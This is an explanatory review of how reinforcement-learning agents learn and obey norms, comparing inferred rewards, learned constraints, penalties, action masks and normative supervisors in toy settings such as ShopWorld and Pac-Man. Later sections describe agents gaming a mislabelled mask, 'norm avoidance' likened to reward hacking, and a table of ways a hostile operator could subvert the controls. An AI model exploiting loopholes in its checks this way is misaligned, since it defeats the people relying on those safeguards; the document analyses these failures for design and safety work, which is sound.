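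A person usually follows many norms, some of which conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, infer how much weight a demonstrator gives each norm. The operator supplies the norms as linear temporal logic formulas, and the method assumes that the demonstrator tries to minimise a weighted sum of the norms' violation costs. It starts with estimated weights, computes how an agent with those weights would act, and adjusts them to bring that behaviour closer to the recordings.

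The test used a three-by-three grid. The agent started in the bottom-left square and had two norms, to be in the top-left square and to stay out of the square between them. One move in five did not go as intended, so the agent risked entering the forbidden square even when passing beside it. Kasenberg and Scheutz also gave the learner two false norms, the opposites of the real ones. They then gave it ten episodes of ten steps from each of four demonstrators.

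| Demonstrator's behaviour | True weights (good square, bad square) | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad square | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| Goes round through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| Goes round by the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Avoids the bad square and ignores the good one | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

For the first three demonstrators, the inferred weights reproduced the right behaviour in every square, but the weights themselves could still be inaccurate. The first demonstrator cared equally about both norms, but the learner inferred that one mattered twice as much as the other. Both sets of weights produce the same behaviour, because the agent takes the direct route whenever the second weight is less than about 1.8 times the first. For the fourth demonstrator, the learner gave a weight of 0.066 to the false norm of staying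 out of the good square, and chose wrong actions in some squares.

The running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the method impractical for real systems. The violation cost is also a poor measure of wrongdoing because it rises with the length of the violation. Stealing a trinket takes one step, while blocking a doorway may take twenty. Weights can correct for this between different norms, but they can't make a brief, serious breach of a norm count for more than a long, trivial breach of the same norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that duration is probably the wrong measure for real moral norms, and think their approach could use others.

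### One reward for each norm

A waiter should approach guests who want a drink and leave the others alone. Ordinary IRL can learn this norm if the state records who wants a drink, but that greatly increases the number of states.

Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, separate the state from the context. The state covers the agent's own task, such as where a waiter is standing, and the context covers facts that matter to the norms but that the agent cannot change. Each norm has its own reward function. A neural network called the activation function uses the state and context to score each norm and the main task, and the scores add up to 1. The agent maximises either the sum of the rewards weighted by these scores or the single reward with the highest score. The learner is given recorded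 states, contexts and actions, and adjusts the reward weights and the network together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

The separation greatly reduces computation. In each round of learning, a standard method considers every pair of a state and a possible next state. In a room with 225 positions and ten guests, each of whom either wants something or does not, there are 1,024 contexts. A state that included the context would have 230,400 possible values, giving about 53 billion pairs. With separate rewards for the ten guests and the main task, the learner considers the pairs of positions 11 times, for a total of 556,875. An eleventh guest would quadruple the number of pairs in the standard method but add only 50,625 with separate rewards, so computation grows linearly with the number of norms. This is possible because the learner never has to predict how the context will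 change.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated waiter at a cocktail party, set on a 15-by-15 grid. The waiter's main task is to reach the kitchen in the far corner. Guests start wanting drinks or snacks at random times, and the waiter should go to the nearest guest who wants something and avoid the rest. The learner trained on 500 recordings of a simulated expert. Early in training it approached everyone, but by the end it served and avoided guests about as often as the expert did.

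With one guest, three standard IRL methods also learned to serve the guest every time. With five guests, two of them were too slow to test, while the third, Bayesian IRL, learned the task as well as the new method did. The new method's main advantage at the party was therefore that its running time grew more slowly as guests were added, though Bayesian IRL was quicker for the numbers of guests that Guo and colleagues tried. The new method did better in a second simulation, in which a supply car follows a marathon runner and must work out whether the runner will stop at each of five supply points. Bayesian IRL did not learn to tell when the runner wanted help.

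The assumption that the agent cannot change the context excludes many moral norms. In ShopWorld, whether the trinket is paid for depends on what the agent has just done, so this fact has to be part of the state rather than the context. The operator chooses the features and the number of norms in advance. Someone can check which norm the network has activated in a particular situation, but cannot read from the network an explicit rule for when a norm applies.

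### Limits that explain missed opportunities

People often reveal a prohibition by passing up something they would otherwise want. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a traveller who takes the longer of two bridges because there is a lion on the shorter one. An observer who knows that the traveller is in a hurry can infer that something is wrong with the shorter bridge without knowing about the lion.

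In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define inverse constrained reinforcement learning as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints they follow. The operator supplies the reward for the task, and the learner looks for the smallest set of limits that explains why the demonstrators did not get a higher reward.

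Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this on the maximum-entropy model. Each candidate constraint forbids one state, one action or one feature. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate how probable each path would be if nothing were forbidden.
2. For each candidate that no demonstration violates, add up the probability of all the paths it would rule out.
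3. Adopt the candidate with the highest total.
4. Recalculate and repeat, stopping when the next constraint would barely improve the fit to the demonstrations.

Without the stopping rule, the learner would end up forbidding everything that nobody happened to do.

ShopWorld shows when the method can detect a ban on theft. Suppose that every recorded shopper pays, and that a lead of five dollars multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by 2.7. In a shop that catches 5 per cent of thieves, stealing returns 25 dollars more than buying, so the model without constraints predicts that 99.3 per cent of shoppers will steal. A ban on theft explains why none did. In a shop that catches half of all thieves, buying returns 20 dollars more, and the model predicts that only 1.8 per cent will steal. On the measure that Scobee and Sastry use, adding the ban improves the fit by 5.0 in the first shop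 and by 0.02 in the second. Their threshold was 0.1, so the learner would infer the ban only in the first shop. Both results are reasonable given the evidence, but an agent trained in the second shop would have no rule against stealing if it were moved to an unguarded one.

The learner's inference also depends on the reward the operator supplies. If the operator forgot to include the penalty for being caught, the learner would infer a ban in the guarded shop too, even if every shopper there held back only for fear of arrest.

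Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found constraints of all three kinds, but missed a ban on one diagonal move that the demonstrators had no reason to make. They then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, and took the reward from an earlier set of walks without the obstacle. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly included three clear ones.

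Those walkers were avoiding an obstacle. Scobee and Sastry count both legal limits, such as a speed limit, and physical limits, such as an engine's top acceleration, as constraints. Their method does not distinguish between the two, although an agent with a more powerful engine should keep the speed limit and drop the old acceleration limit.

The method also needs every demonstration to respect a constraint in order to infer it. If one shopper in a hundred steals, the learner cannot infer the ban on theft. An attacker could therefore easily keep it from learning a norm by adding demonstrations that violate that norm.

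### From lists to networks and penalties

Checking every state and action one by one is impossible when a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of constraints with a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). They train an agent to maximize its reward within the current limits, compare its paths with the demonstrations, and lower the network's output for what the agent does but the demonstrators do not. A further term keeps the output near 1 unless there is evidence against it, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

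In one test, an agent earns 3 points whenever it moves onto a golden tile on a track. The designers want it to go round the track, but an unconstrained agent earns points by stepping back and forth on one tile. After watching an agent that went round the track, the learner stopped doing this. In other tests, simulated robots, including one whose state was described by 113 numbers, learned not to walk backwards past an invisible line.

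The researchers then gave the limit learned from a four-legged robot to two other robots, one with two disabled legs and one that was simply a moving point. Both performed as well as an expert. In the same test, two simpler methods prevented every violation but forbade so much else that the robots earned less reward than they would have with no constraints. A low violation count alone is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned the right limit.

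Demonstrations of several tasks can help separate a general limit from behaviour specific to one task. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) allows for norms that people sometimes break, such as a speed limit in an emergency, by giving each constraint a penalty. The method uses maximum-causal-entropy IRL to learn the reward that explains the demonstrations, then subtracts it from the known task reward to get the penalties. It also handles random outcomes, which the two earlier methods handle only approximately.

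Because the task reward is known, the inferred penalties are on the same scale. Suppose that 98 of 100 shoppers pay in the shop that catches 5 per cent of thieves, with the same five-dollar unit as before. The penalty for theft must cancel the 25 dollars that stealing gains and add the 3.9 units, or 19 dollars, that a 98 per cent majority implies, for a total of about 44 dollars. Using one scale avoids the mismatch that arises when an operator adds an inferred reward to a task reward, but it also means that a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. If the trinket's price rose above 50 dollars, an agent that maximised the task reward minus the penalty would steal it.

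Glazier and colleagues also convert the penalty for something into a probability that it is forbidden. A penalty equal to the typical spread of the rewards becomes 50 per cent, and one twice as large becomes 73 per cent. A penalty of zero still becomes 27 per cent, so the figures are useful for comparing constraints but aren't literal probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on random grids with 100 simulated demonstrations at a time, and it almost never reported a constraint that did not exist. They did not count the constraints it missed, because demonstrations provide no evidence about places that nobody has a reason to visit. This is reasonable, but it means that a learner that found no constraints would score perfectly on this measure. The stronger evidence is that the learned agents' paths were close to the demonstrators' and became closer with more demonstrations. When the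 researchers moved the coloured squares, the start and the goal, an agent that kept its old penalties learned the new grid faster than one that started from scratch.

### Folding a limit into the reward

A separate constraint may seem unnecessary if a penalty can represent it. Inferring one is also awkward, because the learner has to adjust the constraint, the strength of the penalty for breaking it and the agent's policy, which all depend on one another. A simpler method combines the constraint and the penalty strength into one correction added to the known reward. In earlier experiments, this worked just as well.

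*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the simpler method, correcting the reward, can fail when the environment changes. In its example, an agent can take two paths to a goal, one worth 2 that crosses a forbidden square and another worth 1. A correction of −1.1 for the forbidden square reduces the first path to 0.9, so the agent takes the second. In a slightly different environment, the paths are worth 2.1 and 0.9. The same correction reduces the first path only to 1.0, so the agent crosses the forbidden square, which a hard constraint would still have prevented.

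The same thing can happen in ShopWorld. When stealing returns 55 and buying returns 30, a correction of −26 to stealing is enough to make an agent pay. If the trinket's price then rises by five dollars, buying returns 25, stealing with the correction returns 29, and the agent steals. The behaviour of perfectly honest shoppers shows only that the size of the correction must be at least 25, so the learner has no reason to choose 26 rather than 26,000.

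In return, learning the corrected reward takes less data. Yue and colleagues derive upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs. Leaving aside some other terms, the bound for explicit constraints is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. A method may need fewer samples than its upper bound, but learning the corrected reward was also faster in their experiments.

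Those experiments used four seven-by-seven grids. After training, the researchers raised the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent and the reward at the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids. Agents with corrected rewards then entered forbidden squares, while agents with learned constraints came to avoid them and earned as much as the expert. These conditions favoured the constraints, because a large change in reward makes a correction ineffective. But they resemble a common situation in which an operator applies what a system has learned to a more valuable task.

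The guarantee covers only what is forbidden in both environments, so a learned ban on theft will not stop an agent from breaking a new shop's rule against taking photographs. It also applies only to hard constraints. If constraints are soft, a change in the environment can again make a violation worthwhile. Even then, Yue and colleagues find that separate costs withstand changes in the reward better than corrections do.

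A learned limit can also depend on the demonstrator's body. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover the states from which failure is inevitable, instead of the failures themselves. For example, a robot that needs two metres to stop is certain to fall if it is moving at full speed one metre from a staircase, so the learner marks that state as forbidden. The limit would be too strict for a lighter robot that can stop in half a metre, and too lax for a heavier one. Anwar and colleagues' line transferred well partly because it was a fixed place that was out of bounds for every robot.

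### Choosing a reward, a rule or a limit

If the operator can already state the norm, writing it down is usually better than learning it. For example, an operator who has supplied the facts "holding", "paid" and "outside" has already specified most of the rule that customers should pay, and doesn't need nine hours of genetic search to find it. Demonstrations are more useful for finding exceptions to a known rule, or for estimating how people rank it against other rules.

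A single reward suits matters of degree, such as how much time to give up to help someone. It is also the natural choice when the operator doesn't know what the demonstrators are trying to achieve, since constraint inference requires knowing the task reward in advance. Both a single reward and a soft constraint are poorly suited to absolute prohibitions.

Temporal logic is the best fit for norms about the order of events, such as consent before treatment, and for cases where a lawyer or a patient's family must be able to read and dispute the rule. Current search methods work only when the norm is short and the setting is small. For longer norms, an operator could write several candidate formulas and use demonstrations only to choose between them.

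A hard limit is appropriate when a ban should still apply if the system's reward or body changes, and when the people recorded could have gained by breaking the ban but never did. If some of them did break it, the operator has to decide whether they were making legitimate exceptions or doing wrong. The operator should then add legitimate exceptions to the rule and remove recordings of wrongdoing. A soft constraint avoids this decision by averaging both kinds of behaviour together.

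The forms can also work together. A shop robot could learn from its owner which goods to look for, follow a written rule about payment that includes the manager's exception, and use learned limits for where to walk. The evidence is strongest for the learned walking limits. The only human demonstrators in all of these experiments were Scobee and Sastry's 16 volunteers, and the method learned from them where not to walk. Whichever form the operator chooses, the agent still needs a mechanism that makes it comply.

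## Making the agent obey norms, and whether this blocks immoral actions

An operator who has a norm, whether written by hand or inferred from demonstrations, can make an agent follow it in three main ways:

- A penalty lowers the agent's reward whenever it breaks the norm. Wu and Lin's ethics shaping does this.
- A mixture combines the agent's task with norm-following behaviour learned separately, either by adding two rewards together or by switching between two policies.
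- An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A supervisor is a more elaborate mask that works out from a set of written norms which actions to remove.

Penalties and mixtures make a forbidden action less attractive, while a mask makes it unavailable.

### When the trinket becomes more expensive

Suppose the shop in ShopWorld catches one thief in ten (p = 0.1). Stealing then returns 60 − 10 = 50 and buying returns 30, so an agent without norms steals. The operator could make the agent pay by adding a penalty of 25 for theft, or by installing a mask that removes "leave" whenever the agent is holding an unpaid trinket. Suppose the price then rises from 30 dollars to 50.

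| | Price 30 | Price 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | 30 | 10 |
| Stealing, no norm | 50 | 50 |
| Stealing, penalty of 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Stealing, mask | Unavailable | Unavailable |

At the new price, the penalty is too small to stop the agent from stealing, as it was after a smaller price rise with the corrected reward. The agent with the mask still pays.

To prevent theft, the penalty has to exceed the price minus the expected punishment, which is 20 dollars before the price rise and 40 after it. The operator could set it at 1,000 so that price changes wouldn't matter, but a penalty that large can deter the agent from buying if its actions sometimes fail. If one payment in fifty failed without the agent noticing, each attempt to buy would carry an expected penalty of 20. That is more than the 10 that buying returns at the higher price, so the agent would stop shopping. An agent that learns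 from penalties also has to steal a few times to discover them, which is harmless in a simulation but not in a real shop.

Arnold and colleagues describe a grid with two goals and forbid the one with the higher reward. This works like the mask. The grid is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows what a mask has to do. To block a corner square, the mask needs to remove only two moves, one from each neighbouring square.

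If the agent learned its route before the operator added the mask, it will head for the forbidden corner and get stuck beside it. It has to learn with the mask in place to find the way to the other goal. The mask also can't prevent accidental moves. If one move in ten goes in a random direction, an agent standing beside the corner will slip into it on 2.5 per cent of its moves. The operator can widen the mask to cover the neighbouring squares, but the agent will then have to take longer detours. Arnold and colleagues point to planning methods that handle this more systematically by first finding the policies most likely to satisfy the norms, then choosing the one with the highest reward.

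### Switching between two policies in Pac-Man

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, built a mixture for the video game Pac-Man. The player scores 10 points for each of the 97 dots in a maze and 500 for eating them all. It loses 500 points if a ghost catches it and one point at every step. Each of two capsules briefly makes the ghosts "scared", and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers chose "do not eat ghosts" as the norm and taught it only through examples.

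The examples came from a program, although the method is meant for human demonstrators. The researchers trained the program with an extra penalty of 1,000 for each ghost it ate, and made 3 per cent of its moves random to imitate human error. From 100 of its games, IRL inferred that eating a ghost was about four times as bad as losing. A policy trained on this inferred reward averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1,269 points per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts was 1,370. A second policy, trained on the ordinary game score, averaged 1,676.

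A third component, the orchestrator, decides at each step which of the two policies will make the next move. The only thing it observes is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. It learns to choose the policy with the higher value of

λ × (norm value) + (1 − λ) × (score value)

where each value includes the immediate reward and the rewards expected later. The operator sets λ between 0 (only the score matters) and 1 (only the norm matters).

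The researchers trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each setting of λ and tested it on 100 more. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when λ was above 0.22. At moderate settings, the agent played for points until it ate a capsule, switched to the norm-following policy while the ghosts were scared, and then switched back. This makes sense because the agent can break the norm only while a ghost is scared. Anyone watching can see which policy is in control at each moment, which is why Noothigattu and colleagues combined policies instead of rewards. However, observers still can't tell why either policy prefers a particular move.

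A rough calculation explains the sudden change. After the researchers rescaled the inferred reward to match the game's, eating a ghost scored about −930 under the inferred reward and 200 in the game. If nothing else counts, the two balance when 930λ = 200(1 − λ), or λ = 0.18, which is close to the observed tipping point. If ghosts were worth 400 points, the balance point would rise to 0.30, and an agent with λ set at 0.25 would probably start eating them. The mixture therefore has the same weakness as a penalty, since λ sets how many points outweigh a violation.

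Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a more basic objection, drawing on the branch of philosophy that studies what all normative standards, including those of morality and self-interest, have in common. On their view, a designer can call an agent's behaviour moral only if the system contains a separate moral standard to judge it by. The reward that IRL inferred in Pac-Man is not such a standard, because it also includes credit for eating dots and winning. Under the inferred weights, eating 342 dots would offset eating one ghost. The maze has only 97 dots, so the problem never arose in these tests, but in a larger maze an agent could score well on the supposed moral reward while breaking the norm.

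### Combining the norms of several people

Some norms require an agent to do something, such as rescuing people, and blocking individual actions is a poor way to enforce them. Peschl (2021) makes this point in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* and proposes a mixture of rewards instead. Peschl tested this in a simulated warehouse fire, where the robot's official task was to spend as much time as possible on one square, which could represent putting out the fire or calling for help. Lost workers wandered around the warehouse, and the robot could save them by moving onto their squares within 100 steps.

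Peschl supplied ten human demonstrations that tried to save the workers and ignored the official task. The system used adversarial IRL, a version of maximum-entropy IRL, to infer a reward from them. In this method, a neural network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, while the agent learns to behave more like the demonstrators. The agent then maximised a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the official one. With a weight of 0.1 on the inferred reward and 0.9 on the official one, it both saved people and spent time on the square. The demonstrators did not need to show how to do the official task, which helps when people know what is right but not how to do the robot's job.

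That system assumed that all the demonstrators followed consistent norms. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, drop the assumption. Their method has two stages:

1. Infer a separate reward from each demonstrator's behaviour, and rescale the rewards so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger.
2. Train an agent on a weighted sum of these rewards. At intervals, show someone two recordings of the agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and use the answer to revise the weights.

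The second stage uses the Bradley–Terry formula. It starts from a wide range of possible weights, and each answer makes some of them less likely. The system picks pairs of recordings for which either answer would rule out many possibilities, and trains the agent on the average of the weights that remain plausible. Peschl and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, the resulting policy is a compromise that minimises the weighted average of its divergences from the behaviour that each inferred reward predicts.

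In the first test, the robot had 75 steps on a six-by-six grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher, and its official reward was for time spent at the extinguisher. The test used a single set of 50 norm demonstrations, generated by a program that saved as many people as it could. Another program answered the questions. It always preferred the recording in which the robot saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 10 questions, the robot consistently saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher than it could have. After 25, its behaviour closely matched the preferences.

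The second test, on a 16-by-16 grid, gave the robot more to do. It had 12 parcels to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and eight vases to avoid breaking. It had only 50 steps, so it had to choose among the tasks. Peschl and colleagues set different target shares for delivering, helping and cleaning, and report that the robot could adapt to a variety of them.

The method needs few questions and makes disagreement between demonstrators explicit. But whoever answers the questions decides whose norms prevail, and in these tests no real person answered them. The rule used in the first test put saving people strictly first, whereas under a weighted sum, enough time at the extinguisher can always outweigh a life. The robot saved everyone because the learned weights suited the size of the grid and the length of the task.

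### A supervisor that reasons about norms

A mask for ShopWorld needs only one rule, but a mask for traffic law needs many rules that interact. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car at a red light, which must not proceed but may turn right if that is safe. To apply this, a program also needs definitions under which turning right counts as proceeding and, for example, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

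Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describe a "normative supervisor" that does this reasoning while the agent is running. At each step:

1. A labelling function lists the facts that hold in the current state.
2. The supervisor combines these facts with the norms, written in defeasible deontic logic. In this logic, most rules hold only until an exception or a higher-priority rule defeats them.
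3. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the best of the rest.
5. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the set of norms it violates, and leaves only the least bad.

The supervisor doesn't need the transition probabilities, and the prover's running time grows only linearly with the size of the problem. An operator can also change the norms without editing the agent's reward by hand.

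Neufeld tested the supervisor on a small version of Pac-Man, with one ghost on a five-by-three grid. The only obligation was to be benevolent. Under further norms, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue (scared) ghost counts as eating a person. Neufeld also used the theorem prover during training, penalising the agent for every action that the prover found to be forbidden. Each agent played 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games.

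| Training | Supervisor during test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score and penalty | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Score and penalty | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The penalty alone prevented five-sixths of the violations. The supervisor alone prevented all of them but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that relied on eating the ghost. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns that a road is private only when it reaches the gate, and has to turn back when it could have planned another route from the start. The agent with both the penalty and the supervisor had learned to take the norm into account when planning, and it won more games than any other.

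The row for the penalty alone combines two agents with identical results. One maximised a weighted sum of score and penalties. The other ranked the two goals, first finding the actions with the fewest expected violations and then choosing the one with the best expected score. Ranking avoids having to decide how much score a violation is worth. In ShopWorld, an agent that put the norm first would pay any price it could afford or leave empty-handed, because neither involves a violation. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies break the fewest norms, but with a weighted sum, the weight on the norm still has to be large enough.

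The ranked agent still ate ghosts about 142 times in 1,000 test games. Most of these violations must have been avoidable, since adding the supervisor reduced them to one. The proofs apply to the policy an agent would reach with perfect learning, and this agent did not reach it after 9,000 games on a tiny grid.

When Neufeld added a norm that explicitly permitted eating the ghost, the trained agents went back to eating an average of 0.851 ghosts per game. This is the right response to an exception, but it also shows that the agents' behaviour depends heavily on who writes the norms.

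Alcaraz's thesis extends this idea with a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO, in which a set of advisors teaches a reinforcement learner right from wrong, as the cricket does for Pinocchio. Each advisor represents a party with a stake in what the agent does, such as the user, the police or the manufacturer. For each norm, the advisors put forward arguments about whether it applies in the current state. One argument can defeat another, so an emergency might suspend the ban on speeding, and a further fact might restore it. A judge component turns the result into a violation signal, from which the agent learns.

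Writing all these arguments by hand would be a lot of work, so Alcaraz also provides an algorithm that extracts them from data. Knoks and Slavkovik favour systems of this general kind, which can justify a verdict by listing the considerations for and against it.

### What can be guaranteed

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can guarantee ethical behaviour under certain conditions, and show how to calculate the smallest weight that does so. Their example is a "public civility game", in which rubbish blocks an agent's way to work. The agent can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit a passer-by, or carry it to a bin. The agent earns 20 for being at its destination and loses 1 at every other step. A separate ethical reward gives −1 for hitting the passer-by and +1 for using the bin.

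Only three policies are best for some weight on the ethical reward. The values below are discounted totals:

| Policy | Own reward | Ethical reward | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish without regard for others | 4.67 | −0.50 | Below 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting anyone, but does not fully pursue the ethical reward | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

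The last threshold is the weight at which the second and third policies are equally good. The third earns 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 less of the agent's own reward and 0.12 more ethical reward, so the threshold is 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose a weight of 7.1, and within 1,500 rounds an agent using ordinary Q-learning settled on taking the rubbish to the bin.

The same calculation for ShopWorld gives a minimum weight of 20 when the trinket costs 30 dollars and 40 when it costs 50. The guarantee therefore covers only the environment for which the operator calculated the weight. If all of the agent's own rewards in the civility game doubled and its ethical reward stayed the same, the thresholds would double to 10.4 and 14. An agent with a weight of 7.1 would then throw the rubbish without regard for others.

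The proof also requires a finite environment, norms that do not contradict one another, and at least one policy that obeys every norm while earning the highest possible ethical reward. The agent also has to find the best policy. Q-learning does this in a small game with enough practice, but Neufeld's agents did not quite get there. Until an agent finds that policy, it can break the norms and learns from the penalties.

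A mask offers a simpler guarantee. An agent will never choose an action that the mask has removed, however large the reward and however badly the agent has learned, provided that every action passes through the mask and that nobody switches it off. This is as close to certainty as any of these methods comes, but it applies to actions that the system has classified as forbidden. For the mask to block every immoral action, five more things must be true:

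- The labelling function is always right about the facts.
- The norms are ranked correctly wherever they conflict.
- The agent always has at least one acceptable action.
- No harm can result from a series of steps that are each permitted.
- The list of norms is complete and correct.

A small closed environment such as ShopWorld can meet all five. In a real shop, every one of them can fail.

### Wrong labels

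A mask can stop the agent from stealing only if the system can detect whether the agent has paid. Suppose the system wrongly records the trinket as paid for in one check out of fifty. An agent that tried to walk out once per visit would get away with stealing 2 per cent of the time. But an agent that maximises reward can keep picking the trinket up and putting it down until "leave" becomes available. Each attempt lowers its reward by 0.2 for the time taken, so the wait lowers it by about 10 on average. With the price at 30 and p at 0.1, stealing then returns about 40, compared with 30 for buying, so the agent steals on every visit.

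The single ghost eaten under full supervision in Neufeld's test was the result of a rarer kind of labelling problem. Pac-Man ate the capsule and ran into the ghost at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose the move, so the norm protecting scared ghosts did not apply. To prevent this, the labelling function would have to describe an action's immediate effects as well as the current state.

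### Conflicting norms

Most systems resolve conflicts between norms with a priority order. Neufeld's example is a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. If the duty to save the child ranks above the speed limit, the prover allows the speeding and the agent receives no penalty. That seems right when the emergency is nobody's fault. But if the agent's carelessness caused the emergency, some penalty might teach it to avoid such situations, and the system can't distinguish between the two cases.

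Knoks and Slavkovik object to any ranking that is fixed for every situation, including one that Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors use in later work. A child's welfare does not always outrank a promise. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but keeping a promise to deliver someone's heart medicine matters more than fetching a child's lost toy. In that later work, the agent's own achievement can also rank above some of the ethical values, so the agent sometimes learns to put its own goal before a moral one.

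In their 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set genuine dilemmas aside. They follow Russell's argument that when there are good reasons on both sides, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This is reasonable for evenly balanced cases, but it does not help with the more common conflicts whose right answer depends on details the ranking ignores.

### No acceptable action

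If every available action breaks a norm, even standing still, a strict mask leaves the agent with no permitted action. The supervisor's least-bad rule is a sensible response, but its score has to reflect how serious each violation is. If it only counted violated norms, it would rank one grave wrong above two trivial ones. The supervisor also works one step at a time, so it can let the agent reach a situation where only bad actions remain.

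Some norms apply only after another norm has been broken. Suppose a robot ought to pay and, if it does not pay, ought to tell the shopkeeper. Neufeld shows that the penalty method can't handle such norms. Because the robot can take only one action at a time, the duty to pay implies that every other action is forbidden. Telling the shopkeeper and walking away therefore receive the same penalty, so the robot has no reason to tell the shopkeeper. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, address such duties by training agents to minimise penalties for violating norms written in temporal logic. They report success in case studies that also cover exceptions and time-related duties.

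### Harm from permitted steps

Exceptions give an agent a way around a norm. Suppose the shop's norm against leaving with unpaid goods has an exception for the manager, and the labelling function identifies the manager by a badge. The norms then allow an agent to pick up a badge and to leave with an unpaid trinket while wearing the badge. An agent that learned to do both would steal without attempting any action that the mask forbids.

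Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designer did not intend. The thesis defines norm avoidance and offers methods for reducing it. But an agent may have a good reason for doing something that happens to suspend a norm, so Alcaraz tests cases that differ in three respects: whether the agent or something else suspended the norm, whether the agent could have reached its goal without any violation, and whether it had another goal that required it to pass through the state that suspends the norm. In the shop, a robot that puts on a badge because the manager asked it to fetch stock is behaving well, even though its actions may look exactly like the thief's.

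Permitted actions can also combine to cause harm without any exception to the norms. A robot allowed to carry goods to the door and hand things to customers could give someone outside a trinket that hasn't been paid for. The operator can forbid this sequence in temporal logic once somebody has thought of it, but a mask that checks each action separately will miss it.

### Missing and mistaken norms

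Neufeld's system penalises the agent only for actions that the prover can show to be forbidden, and allows everything else. If the operator forgets to include a norm against swapping price labels, the agent may swap them, and its record will show no violations. A norm may also be missing because the demonstrators had no reason to break it, in which case constraint inference can't detect it. The operator could instead allow only actions on an approved list. This would be safer for a robot with a narrow job, but would prevent it from helping in any emergency that required an unlisted action.

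An agent can also have a norm that is wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", an example by Abel and colleagues in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It can ask a companion before acting. The agent gets a reward of 1 for baking the cake if baking is ethical, or 3 for killing three people if killing is ethical. The best policy is to ask and then do whatever the answer implies, which Abel and colleagues present as the sensible result. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if the companion says killing is ethical, killing the three people is morally right by the system's own standard. A mask built from that answer would block the agent from baking the cake.

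## How whoever controls the system can turn it to harm

The operator can always switch off a mask, which then guarantees nothing. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a position paper on engineering machine ethics, distinguishes systems that people deliberately build to behave unethically from systems that others induce to misbehave. Outsiders have to gain access first, for example by corrupting the data the system learns from, but the operator already has it, having made every choice described so far, from whom to record to where the finished agent will work.

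### Seven controls

| Control | What a hostile operator could do in ShopWorld | Where the change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | Record thieves, or discard honest shoppers | In the recordings, if an inspector can also see the discarded ones |
| Features | Leave out whether the agent has paid | In the list of features, but only as an omission |
| Labelling function | Count unpaid goods as paid for | In a comparison with independent facts, such as till receipts |
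| Ranking of norms | Put "obey the owner" above "do not steal" | In the written norms, if others may read them |
| Sign and weights of the reward | Reward theft, or reduce the weight on paying | In the weights, if they are readable, and in behaviour if the change is large |
| Mask | Remove it | In the installed software, and in behaviour |
| Place of deployment | Move an agent that learned from fearful shoppers to an unguarded shop | Nowhere in the system, which stays the same |

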